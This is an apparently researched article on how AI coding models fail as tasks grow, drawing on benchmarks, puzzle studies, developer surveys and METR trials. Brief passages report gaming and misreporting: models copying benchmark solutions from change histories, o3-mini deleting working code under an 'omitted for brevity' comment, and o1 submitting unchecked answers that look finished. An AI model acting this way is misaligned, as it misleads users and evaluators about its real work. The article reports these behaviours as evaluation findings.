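The study left out GPT-4o and o1, but it included a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If maintainers also turned down half of GPT-4o's and o1's passing patches, the models' success rates on the easiest group, repairs of under 15 minutes, would fall to about 28% and 34%, both below 50%. This is a guess, since the rejection rate for small repairs could well be lower.

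### Newer models and SWE-bench Pro

On SWE-bench Verified, performance still declined with task length in 2025, but that decline has almost disappeared from the newest results. Vals AI ran all the models below with a minimal scaffold whose only tool runs shell commands.

| Model | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
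| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% |

Contamination makes it hard to tell how much of this is real. GPT-5.6 Sol still lost accuracy when it had to fix three bugs at once in the CodeWalk experiments. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a harder replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its repairs average 107 lines across 4.1 files, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, which makes them about twice as large as the Verified repairs that take over an hour. At launch, GPT-5 led with 23.3%, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%.

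OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have the same over-strict tests and missing requirements as before, but engineers also judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

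The strongest current models solve about 99% of the repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, so it is too easy to show where their success rate falls to 95%. Finding that point requires larger tasks or private code.

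## Did o1's reasoning raise the limit?

o1's reasoning raised the limit most on contest problems, where the program is short and the hard part is finding the right algorithm. It helped less on larger pieces of software. On paired web components, for example, o1-preview fell about as far below its independence baseline as GPT-4o did. Apple researchers who tested models on puzzles, with and without reasoning, found that it postponed failure but did not prevent it.

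### Contest problems

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and rates competitors using the Elo system, best known from chess. OpenAI simulated its contests and calculated the rating each model would have earned. The last row shows a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for contests.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Share of human competitors below it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
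| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93% |

Codeforces rates its problems on the same scale. A problem has a rating of 1500 if a competitor rated 1500 has an even chance of solving it at first sight, as Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, explain. A model's rating is therefore roughly its 50% failure threshold, with difficulty measured by how well people do. If the usual Elo curve also holds for problems, a competitor rated r solves a problem rated d with this probability:

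1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))

Problems in the site's easiest division had an average rating of 1276 in 2024. The formula predicts that GPT-4o would solve a typical one 6% of the time and o1 91% of the time. In the hardest division that Quan and colleagues tested, where the average was 2106, it predicts almost 0% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. By this estimate, reasoning helped most on problems slightly too hard for GPT-4o, and much less on those hard for both models.

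The ratings somewhat overstate how well the models do in everyday use, because OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem. More attempts help a great deal. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored above the gold-medal threshold on problems from an international programming olympiad.

Quan and colleagues checked the pattern independently by submitting models' programs to Codeforces. They used 387 problems from May to November 2024 and allowed eight attempts at each. o1-mini earned a rating of 1578, ahead of nearly 90% of human competitors. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, came second at 1261. The remaining models all ranked in the bottom quarter of human competitors.

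Later reasoning models still did worse as problems got harder. *OJBench* (2025) introduced a new set of contest problems and compared it with LiveCodeBench. Both sort their problems into three difficulty levels. The table gives the pass@1 of o4-mini, which replaced o1-mini. The LiveCodeBench run used a low reasoning setting.

| Problem set | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 97.8% | 76.4% | 36.6% | 63.7% |
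| OJBench | 83.3% | 51.3% | 5.8% | 33.3% |

o4-mini's success rate falls below 80% somewhere between easy and medium problems on both sets. The labels are not interchangeable, though, since it did far worse on OJBench's hard problems than on LiveCodeBench's.

### A test where o1 did worse

In *Web-Bench*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking on longer projects. The benchmark has 50 web projects that would each take a senior engineer four to eight hours. A model builds each project in 20 steps, each adding a feature to the code from earlier steps. The score, also called pass@1, is the share of the 20 steps that a model completes before its first failure. GPT-4o scored 17.2%, or between three and four steps, and o1 scored 10.4%, or about two.

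The output token limit probably accounts for much of o1's poor result. Xu and colleagues capped OpenAI models at 8,192 output tokens per request, including o1's hidden reasoning, while OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 for reasoning and output. The best score on this benchmark, 25.1%, went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, so reasoning did not hurt models in general. But o1 could lose to GPT-4o when the software running it left too few tokens for reasoning.

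### How the failures changed

Kwa and colleagues at METR read a random sample of failed runs and gave each run one label for what had gone wrong. The GPT-4 in this comparison is the November 2023 version, which is older than GPT-4o.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or logic | 6 | 7 |
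| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often got stuck, for example by running the same broken command repeatedly, but o1 rarely did. "Giving up early" covers runs in which the model submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer, often before it had looked at all the code it needed. A user would therefore be more likely to see o1 fail by submitting an answer that looks finished than by getting stuck.

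The table overstates the increase in giving up because it counts only failures. o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. GPT-4 failed about 70% of its attempts at HCAST tasks and o1 about 46%. If the sampled runs were typical, giving up early ended about 18% of all GPT-4's attempts and 23% of o1's, a small difference for samples of this size. Repeating a failed action ended about 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 3% of o1's, a gap too large to put down to chance.

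Reasoning may not explain all of that improvement. Kwa and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, was already better than earlier models at recovering from mistakes. o1 also ran in a more elaborate scaffold, which chose among several commands at each step and so could avoid a bad command that GPT-4's scaffold would have run.

In other examples, o1-preview understood the task better. One task was to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o looked only at buildings completed in 1972, while o1-preview correctly included older ones.

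### Apple's puzzle experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models can still solve a problem as it grows. They used puzzles rather than software because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and check every move with a simulator. The paper later appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

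There were four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of checkers. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people across a river in a small boat, following rules about who may be left together. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

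The main comparison used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was built from. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o. The researchers also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They did not test GPT-4o or o1, and they left OpenAI's models out of the main comparison because OpenAI hides their reasoning. Each model had about 25 attempts at every puzzle size.

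The results fell into three ranges:

- On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models often found the right answer early and then went on exploring wrong ones.
- On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better.
- On large puzzles, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

Shojaee and colleagues called the last result a collapse. It began at seven or eight disks on Tower of Hanoi, which take 127 or 255 moves, but at only three pairs on River Crossing, which take 11. Reasoning models wrote less reasoning near the collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the correct algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the model then only had to carry out the steps.

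Some of the suddenness comes from the way Tower of Hanoi grows. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. Suppose that it had the same small chance of error on every move, about 0.7%, and never corrected a mistake. The independence baseline then gives these success rates:

| Disks | Moves | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
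| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. A steady error rate could therefore look like a collapse at nine disks without any change in how the model works.

A steady error rate can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 on the twelve-disk one. If the error rate were steady, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. Early steps seem to get harder when the whole task is longer, as Zhao also found with lists of steps.

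### Three objections

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the design of the experiments caused the collapse.

The first objection was that models ran out of tokens. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain the failures there. Lawsen accepted this after correcting an earlier calculation, and argued instead that models choose to stop early, citing one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That doesn't explain why the first error on eight disks typically came early, at around move 40.

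*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the same objection by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves, then repeating this until the model solved the puzzle or made an error. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Short answers removed the limit on length, but every move still had to be right. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without finishing.

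The second objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three people, but the experiment counted failures on those puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and pointed out that models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs, the most that can cross in a boat for three. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, much as the number of lines is for code.

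The third objection matters most for programming. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy", in under 5,000 tokens, while the list of moves would take about 330,000. The program is short whatever the number of disks:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
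        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print(n, source, target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

The program has a cyclomatic complexity of 2. Measured by code size, the 15-disk puzzle is no harder than the three-disk one. However, Lawsen ran too few trials to give exact figures, and the program is a textbook exercise that every model has probably seen many times. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that letting a model write a program would avoid the question.

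The evidence still supports a fairly narrow finding that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when carrying out a long procedure by hand, even when they had room to finish and were given a correct method. The claim that they had reached a fundamental limit on reasoning is much weaker, because the River Crossing evidence was partly faulty and a small error rate can produce a sudden drop in accuracy on a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each increase in size.

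A programmer can usually avoid the problem by running the code instead of asking the model to predict its output. The finding matters more when a model has to trace a long program without running it, for example to find a bug it cannot reproduce.

### Reasoning models in 2026

More recent models still fail abruptly on large puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku-like grids, at four levels of difficulty.

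| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

GPT-5's performance declined gradually over the first three levels, and it almost completely failed the fourth. Unlike the models in Apple's tests, these models did not reduce their effort as they approached failure. Kimi K2 wrote an average of about 10,600 tokens on trivial puzzles and 61,300 on hard ones, but still solved almost none of the hard ones.

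Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found sudden drops in accuracy on nine puzzles, with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still did well. But the researchers define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and even a gradual decline has such a point. They also treat a sudden drop as a sign that a model isn't really reasoning, although their formula for Tower of Hanoi, like the table above, gives a sudden drop for any model with a small, steady error rate.

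Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may fail only on much larger puzzles. Puzzle results are also a poor guide to where a model fails on code. The performance of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5, declined much more gradually on the CodeWalk bug repairs.

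## Where did users say the bugs began, and how far can their reports be trusted?

Users of o1 and similar models put the limit of reliable code anywhere from a few hundred lines to more than 3,000, and one ChatGPT user couldn't get past half a page. These reports are weak evidence of where the models begin to fail. Most describe a program that worked or didn't, without giving the number of attempts, and programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

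### What users reported

The most useful reports give the size of the program. On OpenAI's user forum, KingAmada wrote in *O1 Is better at coding long code* that o1 had sometimes produced over 3,000 lines that worked well and had sometimes failed to deliver. *All you need is o3*, a blog post from early 2025, gives the clearest limit. It is by a developer with forty years of programming experience who had just spent a week building tools in C# and Rust. Despite the title, the model was o3-mini on its high reasoning setting, an o1-class model. It could write a little over 1,000 lines in one go but struggled beyond that. Six months earlier, the developer added, anything over a few hundred lines had been "next to impossible". That was in GPT-4o's period, before o1-preview came out.

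In *ChatGPT o3 is the Real Deal*, Panchekha, who teaches computer science at Utah, tested the stronger o3 about a week after its release in April 2025. The test was a month-long project from a graduate course, a tool that proves small Python programs correct. In about two hours, o3 and o4-mini wrote some 350 lines covering roughly the first half. The code worked, but Panchekha had to find one serious bug for the models. A function that should have replaced one expression with another also altered the original, so later steps gave wrong answers.

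*o1 Turns Pro*, a December 2024 blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects early reactions to o1 and to o1 pro, a version that used more computing power and cost $200 a month. Riley Goodside estimated that on the kind of problem o1 solved half the time, o1 pro succeeded 90% of the time. A developer debugging a card game wrote that o1 generally found the cause of a bug on the first try if it had enough of the code.

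Two forum comments are vaguer about where the bugs began. One commenter, who regularly built side projects with AI, had seen every model fail at "some moderate level of complexity". The models could write functions and prototypes but lost track of large projects. The other wrote that about 90% of o1's code worked first time, and asked whether the people complaining wanted "insanely difficult code". Someone else in that discussion reported getting only garbage. A third person there reported finishing several days' work in a few hours, but only by throwing away bad edits and pointing the tool to examples in the existing code.

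| When | Model | Program | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | Not stated (Goodside) | Some problems solved about half the time |
| December 2024 | o1 | Card game, debugging | Usually found the bug on the first try |
| Late 2024 or later | o1 | Not stated (forum comment) | About 90% worked first time |
| Before o3's release | All models so far | Side projects (forum comment) | Failed at "some moderate level of complexity" |
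| Early 2025 | o3-mini | C# and Rust tools (*All you need is o3*) | Good up to about 1,000 lines |
| Early 2025 | o1 pro | File comparison tool, about 9,000 lines (same post) | Plausible program with the central algorithm missing |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Program checker, about 350 lines (Panchekha) | Worked, with help on bugs |
| April 2025 or later | o1 | Not stated (KingAmada) | Sometimes over 3,000 lines, sometimes a failure |

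### Why the reports disagree

Several of these reports can be true at once, even of the same model, because they describe different work. On single web components, o1-preview and o1-mini passed 95% and 94% of the tasks, close to the commenter's 90%. On METR's HCAST tasks, many of which take a person an hour or more, o1 succeeded 54% of the time, close to Goodside's half.

Reported line counts can also measure different things. KingAmada seems to have received 3,000 lines from o1 in a single reply. Panchekha's 350 lines from o3 came in steps, with tests after each one, which gave Panchekha the chance to catch a mistake before the next step built on it. o1 was not about nine times as capable as o3, even though its line count was about nine times as high.

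Hardly anyone counted failures. If the commenter who wrote "90%" had 18 of 20 programs work, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Panchekha was an exception, giving the number of tries for most of the exercises from an undergraduate course on building a web browser. o3 solved the first chapter's four exercises in two, two, three and one tries. In the second chapter, three exercises took one, two and three tries, and the fourth passed on the second try after Panchekha resized an image by hand. Only two of the eight worked first time, a pass@1 of 25%, but o3 solved nearly all of them within three tries, and Panchekha called it "the real deal".

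Users also differ in how thoroughly they check the code. Panchekha's students had unit tests for every exercise, and o3's code had to pass them. A user who only checks that a page loads would count many of o1-preview's failed web components as successes, because they usually looked finished. To that user, the bugs would seem to begin on more complex tasks than they would to a user with good tests.

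Results also depend on the model version and settings, which most reports leave out. A report about "o1" could mean o1 or o1 pro, which had different success rates. o3-mini had several reasoning levels, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly. What the user pasted in matters too. Another developer in *o1 Turns Pro* found that the difficulty with o1 pro was now giving it the right information, rather than the model's ability. A report that o1 "can't handle" a project may mean that the user never gave it the relevant file.

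Finally, people who post are not a random sample of users, because someone with an ordinary week of mixed results has little reason to start a thread.

### When a reply stops early

Some reports of failure describe a limit on reply length, which is a separate problem from bad code. In *ChatGPT's Truncation Is Killing Coding Requests*, a forum user trying to organise thousands of publications wrote that ChatGPT stopped after half a page of code, without closing its brackets. The user tried smaller pieces and downloadable files, but the replies still broke off.

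The output limits from the first section can be converted into rough line counts. *All you need is o3* describes feeding a Google model the whole source code of Windiff, Microsoft's file comparison tool from the 1990s. About 9,000 lines came to about 200,000 tokens, or about 22 tokens per line. More compact code might need about 10. The table assumes that a user follows OpenAI's advice and leaves 25,000 tokens for o1's hidden reasoning.

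| Model | Tokens left for the program | Lines at 22 tokens each | Lines at 10 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16,384 | about 740 | about 1,640 |
| o1-preview | 7,768 | about 350 | about 780 |
| o1 | 75,000 | about 3,400 | about 7,500 |

By this estimate, KingAmada's 3,000 lines would fit in one reply from o1 but not in one from GPT-4o or o1-preview. Part of the advantage users saw in o1 on long programs came from its longer maximum reply rather than better programming.

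The limit also makes the Windiff test weaker evidence. The blogger asked several models to recreate the program in one go, and o1 pro came closest, with believable code for the interface and file handling but no algorithm for comparing files. At 22 tokens per line, the original would take twice o1's 100,000-token limit, and even at 10 it would leave almost nothing for reasoning. If o1 pro had the same limit, it could only have written a shortened version. The blogger also describes no test between 1,000 and 9,000 lines, so the result doesn't show where the model began to fail. Omitting the file comparison was still a mistake, since it is the program's purpose and can take far fewer lines than an interface.

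The output limit does not explain the half-page replies. Half a page of code is perhaps 30 lines, or 300 to 700 tokens, which is at most about 4% of GPT-4o's limit, though the user did not name the model. The user blamed token limits, and ChatGPT agreed when asked, but a model's statements about the software that runs it are unreliable. A very long conversation may have left little space for the reply, or the website may have been at fault.

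A cut-off is usually easy to recognise, because the code ends in the middle of a statement and won't run. The API also labels replies that ended because they hit the length limit. A complete program that fails its tests is evidence about the model's ability. *All you need is o3* describes a case that was harder to spot, in which o3-mini deleted working code and left a comment that the code had been omitted for brevity. The author noticed only several versions later, and restoring the code was tedious.

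### What the Stack Overflow surveys found

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of people about their work every year. Its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how well their AI tools handled complex tasks. The figures below are for professional developers. The last column excludes those who chose an answer that was new in 2025.

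| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, only those who gave a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very well | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Good, but not great | 31.5% | 25.2% | 29.8% |
| Neither good nor bad | 20.9% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Bad | 32.3% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| Very poor | 12.5% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Don't use AI for complex tasks, or don't know | not offered | 15.3% | |

The 2025 page's introduction to these results wrongly states that the share of professionals who thought AI tools struggled with complex tasks fell from 35% to 29%. Those are the shares who thought the tools did well (34.4% and 29.1%). The share who thought they did poorly was 44.8% in 2024 and 41.4% in 2025.

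Excluding the answer added in 2025, the favourable share is 34.4% in both years, while the unfavourable share rises from 45% to 49% and "very poor" nearly doubles. This may not mean that opinion got worse as models improved, because the two surveys probably put the question to different groups. In 2024, 37,021 people answered it, almost exactly the number who said they used AI tools. In 2025, 33,230 answered it, though only about 26,400 had said they used the tools. Even if everyone who picked the new answer was a non-user, at least 1,200 of the ratings came from people who don't use the tools. The share of respondents who use them also rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the new users may have rated the tools more harshly.

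The surveys can't show where the models begin to fail, because each respondent decides what "complex" means. Stack Overflow ran the 2024 survey before o1 existed, and neither year's answers distinguish between models. The surveys are more informative about how the tools fail. In 2024, 65% of professionals named AI tools' lack of context about the codebase as a challenge for their team. In 2025, 66% of respondents had been frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found debugging AI-generated code more time-consuming. The "almost right" complaint agrees with Cui's experiments, where most failed web components were one error away from passing.

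In 2026, the results that Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) puts first are about trust:

| Trust in the output of AI tools | 2026 |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow counts every answer except the refusals as some trust in AI output, and reports that the share is now 87%, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that jump probably comes from the wording. In 2025 people chose between trust and distrust, so a developer who checks every line could reasonably have chosen "somewhat distrust" then and "when I can easily verify it" now. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also cautions that respondents choose to take part and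 mostly hear of the survey through Stack Overflow, and that the 2026 survey no longer asked whether they were professional developers.

How people use the tools is clearer evidence of where they expect failure. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, among developers who used AI in 2026, 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% let it deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In a smaller Stack Overflow poll of 1,100 people that April, 60% blocked AI agents from making system changes without approval (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). Many users therefore keep to work where they can catch a mistake, and they may never find out where a newer model starts to make them.

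### Developers against the clock

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) compared programmers' impressions of AI with measured task times. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, about 15 each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial tests whether skilled people can tell how well such tools are working for them, but it has no direct bearing on GPT-4o or o1.

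| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but developers believed it had taken about 80. They had expected a similar speedup before starting. These developers knew the code very well, and each could compare several tasks done with AI to several done without it, which is far more evidence than most forum posts are based on.

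The developers did judge some things well. In METR's list of likely causes, reproduced by Willison (2025), they reported that AI did worse in large and complex projects, and the weak scores of 2024 and 2025 models on repository benchmarks support this. Their own projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most made major changes to the code they did accept. Programmers are probably more reliable when they describe how a tool failed on a particular job than when they estimate how often it fails or how much time it saves.

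Willison thought the result mainly reflected a learning curve, since people lose time at first when they have to fit a new tool into an established way of working. Of the developers, 56% had never used Cursor, three quarters were slower with AI, and the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster.

Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied that over 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience of prompting language models, which reviewers had considered the important skill before they saw the result. He added that earlier studies had found speed-ups with people who were no more experienced, and that outside experts who knew the developers' backgrounds had still predicted a large gain. He also pointed out that long experience with AI could make people slower without it, which would produce a speed-up for the wrong reason. But he accepted that some skills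 might appear only after hundreds of hours, and the trial could not rule that out. The learning curve is a reasonable explanation of the slowdown, but it doesn't explain why people who were struggling with an unfamiliar tool thought it was saving them time.

One of the 16 developers later suggested a cause. While the model was working, this developer would look at something else and keep looking long after the answer was ready. Repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of the project's conventions used up some of the remaining time saved. Neither loss feels like time spent on the task. Another participant compared the tools to a slot machine, since the chance of an instant fix makes one more attempt more attractive than working the problem out.

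### Why a tenfold gain can disappear

Programmers had been arguing about the same puzzle in the months before the trial's results came out. Some users reported working five or ten times faster, but software did not seem to be appearing or improving any faster. In one online discussion in early 2025, several participants estimated their own overall gain at 5% to 30%.

One of their explanations is that speeding up a small part of the work saves little time overall. A participant had spent about 10% of the working week on mock-ups of user interfaces, and AI made that part about five times faster. That would have cut total working time by only about 8% if nothing else had changed. The total did not fall at all, because the participant made more detailed mock-ups, which they thought improved the products.

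Another explanation is that the gain is immediate and the harm comes later. A programmer sees a feature appear in ten minutes. If it causes a bug two months later, someone else may spend a day fixing it, and nobody connects the repair to the time saved. One participant knew a colleague who swore he was many times more productive while others were quietly trying to keep him out of their projects.

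Two participants in the discussion also gave very different accounts of where the tools stopped working. One built a project of about 14,000 lines of Python in three days, keeping every file the AI worked on to about 500 lines, and thought it would otherwise have taken at least a week. Another found that the tools did poorly even in codebases of moderate size, especially those full of unusual business rules. The first was writing new code in pieces of a chosen size, while the second had to fit changes into existing code, a difference that a total line count doesn't show.

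### METR's follow-up

METR repeated the experiment with newer models in late 2025 and reported the results as changes in completion time, so a negative number means AI saved time (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial who took part again | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so the estimates alone are consistent with no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the estimates suggest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. These may have been the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, since a developer who relies on AI for a task has good reason not to risk having to do it without AI. One participant in the first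 trial had already withheld work that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is redesigning it.

The slowdown of early 2025 should therefore not be applied to current tools, but users may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The trial's 18% cut in time is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast, and even the favourable end of its interval, a 38% cut, gives 1.6. Some of the difference may reflect real gains, because the survey came later and covered different people, and the trial probably missed the tasks with the largest gains.

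Looking back to March 2025, respondents to the same survey estimated that AI had raised the value of their work to 1.3 times what it would have been without it. The first trial was running that month, and its developers were slower with AI. Value and speed are not the same, but METR itself doubts the size of these estimates. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects that they had that trial in mind.

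### From one success to the next

Even a user with an accurate memory has to guess how a model will do on a task it hasn't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa and colleagues describe this guessing with a "human generalisation function", which takes a question and the model's answer and gives the person's new belief about whether the model will get another question right. They collected examples of such guesses and found them predictable. They also found that when mistakes matter a lot, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it.

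An invented example shows how that can happen. Model A writes short functions correctly 90% of the time, and its user sees enough mistakes to give it nothing longer. Model B gets 99% of short functions right, so its user starts giving it long programs too, and it gets 70% of those right. If each user assigns ten short functions and B's user adds ten long programs, A is right on 90% of its tasks and B on only 84.5%, although B is the better model.

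Whether B's user has lost out depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that each correct program saves an hour.

| Cost of a wrong program | Net time saved with A | Net time saved with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 4 hours | 5 hours | 4.5 hours |

o1-class models invited this kind of mistake. People who can win programming contests can generally build simple web pages, so a programmer who watched o1-preview solve a contest problem would expect it to manage a page with two features. Yet o1-preview, which beat most human competitors in OpenAI's simulated contests, failed about a third of Cui's paired web components. A success on a task that is hard for people turned out to be weak evidence about one that is easy for them.

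Vafa and colleagues studied people's guesses in aggregate, so a particular programmer may generalise much better or worse than average. They also expect the guesses to change as people learn what the models can do. They suggest interfaces that help people see where a model performs well. A programmer can get some of the same help by keeping a small set of past tasks and running each new model on them.

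## How can a user find the point where a model starts to fail?

A developer can estimate where a model starts to fail from about 25 to 30 attempts at tasks of increasing size. The method comes from hearing research, where researchers use it to find the quietest sound a person can reliably detect. The estimate applies only to the model, the kind of work and the tests that the developer used.

1. Choose the success rate the work needs, such as 80%.
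2. Choose one measure of size and prepare tasks that grow along it.
3. Write the tests for each task before asking for any code.
4. Run every attempt in a new conversation, with the whole request in the first message.
5. Record every result, including the failures.

### Preparing the tasks

The number of requirements is the easiest measure of complexity to use. The parcel function from the first section has four. Adding a surcharge for remote addresses and a discount for regular customers gives a version with six, and further rules give versions with eight and ten. The language, the libraries and the style of the description should stay the same. If the eight-requirement version also needed a new library, the user couldn't tell whether the added requirements or the library caused a failure.

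A user needs several different tasks at each size, because a model may always fail one particular task for reasons unrelated to size. An easy way to get them is to write a pool of 20 small requirements, with tests for each, and draw as many as needed at random. For example, each requirement might add one figure to the summary of a customer's order. Twenty requirements give 38,760 different sets of six. The threshold will probably come out too high, because these requirements hardly affect one another, while those in real programs often do.

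Writing the tests first makes the developer decide what the program should do, which exposes gaps in the request. The developer should also record the date, the exact model version, the settings, the size of the task and the tests that failed. Memory is unreliable, since the developers in METR's trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster or slower.

### Stricter tests find more failures

Loose tests make a model look better than it is. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but 80 times more tests, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). MBPP+ does the same for MBPP. Yu and colleagues give these pass@1 scores:

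| Tests | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, original | 90.2% | 97.6% |
| HumanEval+, stricter | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| MBPP, original | 86.8% | 93.9% |
| MBPP+, stricter | 72.5% | 78.3% |

The stricter tests doubled GPT-4o's failure rate on MBPP, from 13.2% to 27.5%, and more than tripled o1-mini's, from 6.1% to 21.7%. A user who ran only the original tests would have mistaken most of the faulty programs for correct ones.

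A developer doesn't need hundreds of tests per task to catch such programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* built HumanEval+ by asking a language model for test inputs and then altering them automatically to get many more. The paper also produced a reduced set, 47 times smaller, that was about as effective with fewer than 20 tests per problem.

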